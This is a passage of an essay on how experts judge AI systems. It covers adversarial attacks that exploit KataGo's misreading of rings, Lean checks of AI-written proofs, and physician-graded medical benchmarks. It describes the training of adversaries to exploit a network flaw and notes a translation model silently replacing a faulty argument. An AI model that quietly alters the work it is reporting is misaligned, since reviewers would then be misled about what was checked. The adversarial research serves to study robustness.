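JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. In the one game it won, Pelrine captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere. Its most striking loss was the game it started with nine extra stones, since a top professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone, human or computer.

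Pelrine built a small group where the program was likely to surround it, closed a net around the ring, and made sure he had enough territory for the capture to decide the game. He had to finish the capture before the program responded to the danger. The method works against different programs because it relies on an idea that can be adapted to each game, not a memorized sequence of moves. The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, though even that is remarkable for a novice-level player. Other people have since used the trick against both programs, and against Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

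Some readers thought the computer deserved the credit for Pelrine's wins. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* called its title misleading, because people were carrying out a strategy that took a lot of computing power to find. The author replied that a chess player who prepares with an engine and then wins is still the one who won. That seems fair for Pelrine's games, since he had to recognize when the idea applied and play the rest of the game himself, but his wins don't show that he could have found the idea alone.

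### Who deserves the credit

In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, Wu recalled that the flaw had first come up around 2020 or 2021. He had then tested Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo and found that they made the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues did not know this when they trained the adversary. Their project had grown out of a different position in which KataGo failed, which a team member had built by hand. A person can easily win from that position, but when KataGo played it against itself, the side that should have won lost 40 percent of the time.

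So people had already noticed that programs misjudged rings. The adversary learned to make KataGo build one in almost every game and leave it undefended until it was too late. Pelrine worked out the adversary's method and showed that it worked on other programs. Wu proposed a cause for the flaw and used the adversary's games to improve KataGo's training.

Other amateurs also worked from the published games, which showed them where to look, and they did not need to be masters to understand the flaw. In the *Potential rank inflation on OGS* thread, one of them reduced the method to a few diagrams, and another soon beat a KataGo bot that used only 50 simulations per move. This was probably the win that a member of RobertJasiek's thread credited to a 5 kyu player, ranked far below Pelrine, about two months before Pelrine's wins made the news.

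Professionals had used KataGo for years without discovering how to exploit it, partly because large rings are rare. Wu estimated that they occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, and said that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. Large rings were also rare in the games KataGo played against itself in training, and when they did occur, both sides misjudged them.

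Professionals also had little reason to play the moves that lead there. The adversary plays badly from the start, gives away most of the board and stays far behind for well over a hundred moves. A professional who wants to learn from KataGo tries to play well, and would probably resign long before the ring was in danger. The adversary lost nothing by playing on, and could keep trying strange moves for as long as the researchers paid for the computers.

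### Repairs

Wu started repairing KataGo in December 2022. He spent several hours choosing positions from the adversary's games and making variations by hand, such as changing the number of liberties. About 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games then started from such positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against the new KataGo when KataGo used 1,600 simulations per move.

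Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, against the repaired networks. It won 47 percent of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations and 7 of 40 games against KataGo with 100,000. It still captured a ring, but at the side of the board instead of in the corner. Wu had expected something like this, writing in RobertJasiek's thread that KataGo was learning to recognize rings shortly before their capture, so an attacker could still win by making the capture inevitable much earlier.

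In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was Wu's, which by then included more positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they trained a Go program with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it might not make the mistake Wu had described. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

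| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the last adversary in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by a new adversary | 512 | 81% |
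| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After the arms race, the new adversary won 81 percent of games when KataGo used 512 simulations and 4 percent when it used 4,096. But training this adversary took less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the defended program, and a human expert could reproduce several of the attacks.

In the "gift" attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the study, Wu explained that the rule almost never matters when this shape appears. The network had apparently learned to ignore it. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so a longer search fixes it more easily than it fixes the mistake with the ring.

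Wu also explained that the ring was so hard to repair because rings differ in size, in what lies inside them, and in how many liberties each group has, which makes the number of combinations enormous. Self-play explores ordinary fights well enough for KataGo to learn them, but what it learns there does not carry over reliably to rings. Each adversary finds only one or two combinations that work, so KataGo can learn those and still be weak in many others.

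The transformer's failure suggests that the telephone explanation is incomplete. The other part of Wu's argument, that self-play produces too few rings to learn from, still fits the results. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play contributes to the flaw because it may explore too narrow a range of positions, as Tesauro had warned.

KataGo also adopted transformers in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, says the new networks misread complicated fights less often. They may well handle rings better, but the newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, before KataGo adopted transformers. Tseng and colleagues' own transformer shows that changing the type of network is not enough by itself.

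### Flaws that players already knew

Wu had repaired KataGo by hand before. Self-play programs often misread ladders, the long chases that AlphaGo Zero learned only late in its training. Wu gave KataGo separate code that works out ladders and passes the result to the network, much as AlphaGo's developers had done.

Another weakness was the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner opening named after the professional Mi Yuting. Some variations require an unusual move at a critical moment, and programs missed it. Wang and colleagues, drawing on discussions with Wu, report that a large collection of these variations was added to KataGo's training, but they don't say who first noticed the mistakes. The players' role is clearer for rings. Tseng and colleagues write that more positions were added to KataGo's training as online players found new kinds of ring, until a few tenths of a percent of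 its games started from such positions.

Tseng and colleagues' transformer program had learned without any of these additions, and it had the old weakness. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the professional Ryan Li beat it in a game that he opened with the flying dagger, then lost a rematch without that opening. Li could test for this flaw in one game because players had already seen it in other programs, but nobody would have known to test for the ring.

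### Does it matter if the positions never arise?

Large rings are so rare in normal games that KataGo's mistake hardly affects its average strength. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games can probably ignore it. But *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) points out that an opponent can reliably create such positions with a simple strategy. Their frequency in normal games is therefore a poor guide to how often they will occur against an opponent who is trying to create them.

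In ordinary games, KataGo is still stronger than any person. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it and started each with two extra stones, worth about 17 points. He lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that he won the deciding game by 11.5 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

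Shin opened the second game with the flying dagger, a long sequence that fills much of the board early and leaves KataGo less room to catch up, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He apparently chose it for that reason, not because he expected KataGo to misplay it. After losing the first game, he had thought that winning even once would be hard. Three years earlier, before most of the repairs, Pelrine had given a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and won.

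## Mathematicians checking AI proofs in 2026

A mathematical proof has to cover every case, and a computer can check whether it does. This gives mathematics an outcome signal and makes it the kind of expert work most like a game. The signal is in this respect better than Go's, because ordinary games rarely exposed KataGo's weakness with rings. In autumn 2026, AI companies released proofs much faster than mathematicians could read them. Computers confirmed the most famous one within a day, but they could not check proofs written only in ordinary mathematical prose.

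### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write definitions, theorems and proofs. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that the language suits AI because only a small part of it, the kernel, has to be trustworthy. The kernel checks every step of a finished proof, so it does not matter who or what wrote the proof. Most proofs also build on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that experts have checked.

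The kernel compares a proof with the statement as somebody typed it, which may not be the statement they had in mind. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. This made-up example tries to state it in Lean and then proves the result:

```
import Mathlib

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (big : n > 2) (even : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, (p.Prime ∨ q.Prime) ∧ p + q = n :=
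  ⟨2, n - 2, Or.inl Nat.prime_two, by omega⟩
```

The statement has ∨ ("or") where it should have ∧ ("and"), so the theorem is only that n is the sum of two numbers, at least one of which is prime. The last line proves this with 2 and n − 2, which for n = 10 gives 2 + 8. The proof is correct, but it does not establish Goldbach's conjecture. Chinook once lost a game because a programmer had mixed up "and" and "or". Here there is no opponent to expose the mistake, so somebody has to read the statement to catch it.

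Lean does expose a mistake in stating a theorem if the mistake makes the statement false, because then nobody can prove it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's version also allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

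An expert can spot such a mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are far longer. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. In October 2026 Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions in its statement fill about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. A mistake in one of those definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

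Some code proves little because a crucial part is missing. In May 2025 Mauro González announced *MENTA v6* (González, 2025), a Lean project on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function. Five minutes later another Lean user, Michael Rothgang, pointed to a line labelled a "stub", or placeholder, for the zeta function. An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Jason Rute warned in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of Lean users' discussions, that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

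Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited one. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report, according to their account in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. For important results, people now also run checkers written independently by other programmers, since these are unlikely to share a bug.

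### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line, which would limit how much the number of primes can differ from its expected value. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved this every year and are almost always wrong. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude.

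Alpöge had worked on it with Claude for months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's recollection of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This account is nearly the only evidence outsiders have of how much the guidance mattered, and Anthropic has an interest in how people see Claude's part.

The release of the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. There was no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A referee reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct and answered four questions that Buzzard had published eight days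 before the release.

| Question | How people answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Could it exploit a bug in Lean? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

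Computers did almost all of this work, but the first answer depended on people. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have made the statement easier to suit the proof. The rules of the games had served the same purpose for the game programs, because people had fixed what counted as winning before any program learned to play.

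Alpöge's code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, explained why the five theorems in the code express the two hypotheses. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), he also reports four machine checks, which found no errors. The theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and results) on which the theorems depend. Claude helped Rubinstein run the checks, but the kernels determined whether the proofs passed.

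On November 25, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. By the next day six kernels had accepted it. Normally, after a rewrite this drastic, referees would doubt that the argument still held and would have to start again. With Lean, everything except the theorem statements could change, and a computer could recheck the result in hours.

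Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein worked with three AI models to write a guide for human readers, which was 265 pages long by November 22. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to 13 further assumptions without fully proving any of them. For now, the proof resembles an entry in an endgame database, which gives the right result without an explanation. According to Torres, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

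### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems on October 6. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI estimated that each took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

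OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the papers with code were more reliable, because there was only one error, and it would probably have been in a paper without code anyway. The better reason to trust Lean is that its kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

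OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Within three days, OpenAI had withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent. That figure is not an estimate of how many contain errors, because few people could have read many of them so soon.

Even the papers with Lean code needed an expert's attention. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw Lean code with a paper could easily have assumed that a computer had checked the paper's main result. As of mid-November, nobody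 had systematically run Buzzard's tests on the release, though he had no reason to expect failures.

Somebody has to read the arguments in the papers without code. If each of the 372 problems took a specialist two weeks, one person would need more than 14 years, and nobody could be a specialist in all the fields involved. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a commenter who said most or all of the papers were hard to read, even for experts. The commenter expected that people would eventually understand the proofs and fix them where necessary, but that this would take time.

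There seem to be no 2026 figures on how much these papers have added to referees' work, or on how often experts judge an AI proof correctly without Lean. One case from November suggests how reviewing is changing. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Torres recounts that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

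This suggests that experts can now use AI to find the parts of a long proof that most need their attention. It does not show that the models were better referees than Conrad, who may already have known about the problems. The models may also have raised false alarms that people had to sort out.

### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true while the written proof is wrong. AI models often translate written proofs into Lean, and a model may silently replace a bad argument with a good one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a small example. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a proof that

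x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The proof they supplied incorrectly factorized the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative when x ≥ −1. The model used the correct factorization without being asked, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the code compiled would have concluded that the written proof was correct.

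Mathematicians found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for one of OpenAI's most important results. On September 8, OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", or stop being smooth, in finite time. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI had formalized its results in Lean. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result requires, while the closest estimates in the Lean code need five more, so the code proves something weaker at that step. For another estimate, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

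Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code shows the theorem itself to be correct, and they argue that OpenAI's paper needs ordinary peer review, without saying that it is wrong. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. But this result is about the general task of translating any possible text, including deliberately ambiguous ones, so it does not rule out a reliable comparison of a particular paper with its code.

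Readers who need only the theorem can rely on the code, so this matters mainly to those who rely on the prose, such as students who want to learn the method or researchers who want to use an intermediate estimate elsewhere. The problem didn't arise with the Riemann hypothesis proof because it had no prose.

### Where experts still added something

A few weeks after OpenAI's release, specialists in two areas of theoretical computer science had already checked AI-written proofs. The first proof concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers had long assumed that the time needed must grow essentially as the square of the list's length. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that the exponent can be slightly below 2. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof in an October 2026 paper, so they contributed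 new mathematics as well as checking it.

The other was the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, which the startup Physical Superintelligence proved in November. The proof had a Lean certificate, which was enough to show that the conjecture was true, but according to Aaronson, specialists still went through the proof until they understood it. Their work allows other people to explain the argument and perhaps reuse it.

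Experts also judge how new a result is, which Lean cannot do. When Claude produced an earlier result on the zeta function, it recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. Anthropic reports that Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined how the findings related to previous work, while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

Specialists had divided their work with Lean in a similar way before AI models could write such proofs. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, still had doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean and found that it needed only minor corrections. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

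AI has since made this kind of checking available to individual mathematicians. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how anyone who subscribes to a frontier model can verify their own papers. Referees could then skip much of the line-by-line checking, though they would still have to compare the formal statement with the paper's claims.

The library of definitions needs more care. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that a careless effort would probably do lasting damage. A bad definition affects everything that later authors build on it, while a bad proof affects only one theorem and is easy to replace once somebody has a better one.

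### The Fields medallists' statement

Three days after OpenAI's Navier-Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using the field. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), accepts that language models can solve major open problems, but argues that solving them is only a means to understanding and a sign that somebody has achieved it. Mathematicians normally spend years discussing and simplifying a solution until students can learn it from a textbook. The medallists wrote that if companies produce true-or-false answers ever faster, they could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also complained that companies rushed to announce results without proper explanations or credit to earlier work.

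The medallists object that Lean, as an outcome signal, measures the wrong thing. A chess engine's developers want it to win, so game results measure exactly what they want. Proving a famous conjecture was a good measure of understanding only while people could not do it without understanding something new. The Riemann hypothesis proof, released ten weeks later, is the clearest example so far of a solution that came before the understanding.

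More than 7,000 people had signed the letter within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, explained in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, and others do the reverse. He did not want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that its attitude was wrong. But he agreed that mathematics was facing a crisis.

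In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully digested, and that no individual could absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups even when people had written all of it. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding was the goal but pointed out that universities and journals had long rewarded people for producing papers. He wrote that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at what those institutions had encouraged.

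Relying on other people's proofs is normal, as Nguyen says, but mathematicians who rely on a proof they have not read usually assume that some specialist understands it and can answer questions. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results Lean has verified, but he regards this as an appeal to authority, because he does not know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

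Gowers had a more personal reason to be wary of AI. His group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models then succeeded without the group's insights, which removed one of the main motivations for its work. Gowers called this swallowing the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's term for the tendency of general methods with enough computing power to overtake programs built on human knowledge. Sutton's examples included chess and Go. Gowers still thinks it worthwhile to study how people prove theorems, even if that knowledge is no longer needed to make computers prove them.

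## Doctors and other professionals who grade AI work

Lean can check a proof, and a computer can run code to test whether it works, but no program can check medical advice, a legal memo or an advertising plan in the same way. AI developers therefore ask experts what a good answer looks like and turn their opinions into something a computer can use. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), AI companies have spent billions of dollars creating comparable tests for work other than software engineering, by paying professionals to write down what counts as doing it well.

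### From an opinion to a score

The simplest way to record an expert's judgement is to show the expert two answers and ask which is better. Developers can train one model on many such choices to predict which answers experts prefer, then use its predictions to train another model to produce those answers. Tesauro's comparison training in backgammon used a similar idea. Experts can also write example answers, which a network learns to reproduce by supervised learning.

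A rubric, a list of weighted criteria, records the reasons as well as the verdict. Suppose somebody who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has had a headache since yesterday and asks whether ibuprofen is safe. A model replies that ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause serious bleeding, that paracetamol is usually a better choice, and that the user should see a doctor if the headache gets worse. A strict grader might mark this answer as follows, with made-up criteria and points:

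| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen because of the risk of bleeding | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller, such as paracetamol | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains when the headache needs urgent care, for example after a blow to the head | 7 | No | 0 |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | No | 0 |

A strict grader would give the answer 15 of 22 possible points, or 68 percent. A more lenient grader might accept the advice to see a doctor as meeting the third criterion, which would raise the score to 100 percent. If the answer had also suggested aspirin, which also raises the risk of bleeding, the strict grader would have given it 7 points, or 32 percent.

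A rubric resembles Shannon's evaluation function in that a person sets its weights by hand. Fishtest could improve Stockfish's weights by playing games, but no comparable test shows whether the warning about urgent care should be worth 7 points or 3. Adding up points also lets good advice offset dangerous advice. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, instead uses thresholds that require an answer to cover enough of the criteria.

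### HealthBench and its model grader

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, used rubrics to test models on 5,000 conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it, with a median of 11 per conversation. At one minute per criterion, a physician would need about 20 weeks of full-time work to mark a single model's answers, so a model, GPT-4.1, does the marking.

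OpenAI checked this grader against physicians. Raw agreement can mislead here, because the physicians decided in 77 percent of their judgements that an answer met the criterion. A grader that always said "met" would agree with them 77 percent of the time and be useless. OpenAI therefore used a measure called macro F1, which averages the grader's performance on "met" and "not met". For each label,

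F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the times the grader correctly gave that label, FP the times it gave the label wrongly, and FN the times it failed to give it. Out of 100 judgements, the grader that always says "met" would have an F1 of 154/177, or 0.87, for "met" and 0 for "not met", an average of about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709.

Physicians agreed with each other about as often as they agreed with the model. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that both rates ranged from 55 to 75 percent. They analysed 60,896 judgements and found that physicians split on 22.5 percent of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in their judgements, and most of the rest was specific to the case. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good or bad answers and to split on borderline ones.

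Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. OpenAI could therefore reduce the disagreement by writing clearer test cases, but only a little, because these problems explained about 3 percent of it. A grader that matches physicians this well agrees with them about as often as another physician would, but that doesn't show its grades are correct.

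For HealthBench, OpenAI also had physicians try to improve answers written by its models. The physicians improved the answers of models from September 2024, but not those of models from April 2025. OpenAI used rubrics to measure improvement, so the result may partly reflect how thoroughly the models covered the expected points.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a later comparison in which physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher and found fewer failures in them, such as missed warning signs. OpenAI ran both comparisons on its own models, but the second did not depend on a model grader.

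### Harder tests and training to the rubric

OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32.0 percent for GPT-4o and 59.8 percent for the newer o3. By November 2026, the test had lost much of its value for ranking models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical benchmarks, ran eight current models on HealthBench and excluded the test because it did not distinguish between them well enough.

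OpenAI had already released a harder version, *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), built from physicians' own conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians. It contains 525 cases selected from 15,079, with preference given to those that were difficult for OpenAI's recent models. In about a third, physicians were trying to make the model fail. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric. Specialists also answered every case, again with unlimited time and web access.

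The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 43.7 for the physicians, 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, and 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone. An answer can lose points for leaving things out, so the physicians' score does not mean that most of their advice was wrong. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI built the test and used it on its own models. But choosing cases that were difficult for those models should have lowered their scores.

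The best models now score higher still. *InclusionMed* gives these results on HealthBench Professional:

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Median of ten leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 82.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| Clinical decision-making | 63.6 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| Safety and ethics | 62.5 | 58.9 | 51.0 | 48.8 |
| Medical calculation | 56.3 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 47.0 |

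Developers can also train a model on rubrics, which makes higher scores harder to interpret. The developers of *Cura 1T* (2026), a medical model, found that their base model lost points mainly by leaving out things the rubrics required. Training it to include them raised its average score on HealthBench Professional from 0.503 to 0.601. Only by looking beyond the average did the developers notice that some answers had become much worse, and they discarded this version. They then removed boilerplate from the training examples and shortened the training, and the final model scored 0.662.

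Models now do much of the grading. They can also write rubrics, but not yet as well as experts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a test in which model judges became about 27 percent more accurate when they used criteria written by human experts instead of a model's.

### Doctors with and without AI

A doctor who could reliably tell good AI advice from bad would do at least as well with AI as the AI does alone. Freestyle chess players eventually found this difficult, and so have doctors in several studies.

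Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a median score of 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have prompted it badly or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

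AI helped more in a second trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients instead of diagnosing them. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, though they took about two minutes longer per case. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with ChatGPT-4o diagnosed 77.5 percent of cases correctly, compared with 32.4 percent for those without it. The students with ChatGPT-4o also did better than ChatGPT-4o alone, but the trial used only three cases, so that result is weak evidence about other patients.

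Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined more closely how doctors use AI advice. They gave 46 dermatologists and trainees 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could change their answers. This was not a randomised trial, and a second look at the question might have helped a little even without AI.

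The doctors' first answers were right in 521 of 736 cases. The AI was right in 171 of the 215 cases the doctors got wrong, and wrong in 48 of the cases they got right, so the AI alone was right in 521 − 48 + 171 = 644 cases. A doctor who always chose correctly between the two answers would have been right in 521 + 171 = 692 cases.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 70.8% |
| Doctors with the AI | 82.6% |
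| The AI alone | 87.5% |
| A doctor who always picked the better answer | 94.0% |

The doctors had knowledge that the AI lacked, but on average they would have done better by always accepting its answer. They adopted only 110 of the AI's 171 useful corrections, and kept only 31 of their 48 correct answers that conflicted with the AI's.

Citations helped the doctors recognize good advice but also made bad advice more convincing. Doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. The samples are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Checking an answer against its sources is an obvious way to supervise an AI system, but here it sometimes led doctors to give up correct answers.

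All these studies used written cases that had known answers or rubrics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 real patients in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had AI assistance and 2.0 percent of other patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial had no AI-alone arm, which would have been hard to justify with real patients.

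The results of treatment give only weak evidence of whether care has improved. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in failures from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group, even if patients who shared a clinician were no more alike than other patients. Fishtest played more games than that to test one change to Stockfish. In Kenya, the evidence also depended on experts, who had to decide which events counted as failures.

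### Blind comparisons of professional work

Most professional work has no short list of correct answers, so OpenAI asked professionals to compare finished documents. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations who had an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation compared a model's work with a person's without being told which was which, though Grok's work occasionally included its name. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons.

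The comparisons were slow. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes on average, while doing the task from scratch took 404. Suppose a professional asks GPT-5 to do a task, reviews the result and starts again by hand if it is not good enough. GPT-5's work beat the human version 39 percent of the time, and the model needed about 4 minutes per task. If only the winning results are good enough to use, the expected time is

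4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 359 minutes

which saves only about 11 percent. If the model's work were always good enough, the task would take 113 minutes, almost all of it spent on checking. A better model therefore increases the share of the work that consists of judging, and with it the incentive to automate the judge.

Patwardhan and colleagues built such a judge from GPT-5. It agreed with the professionals 66 percent of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. Chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, so the automatic judge achieved about three quarters of the professionals' agreement beyond chance. It was less reliable on work by OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own answers. The team still recommended human experts.

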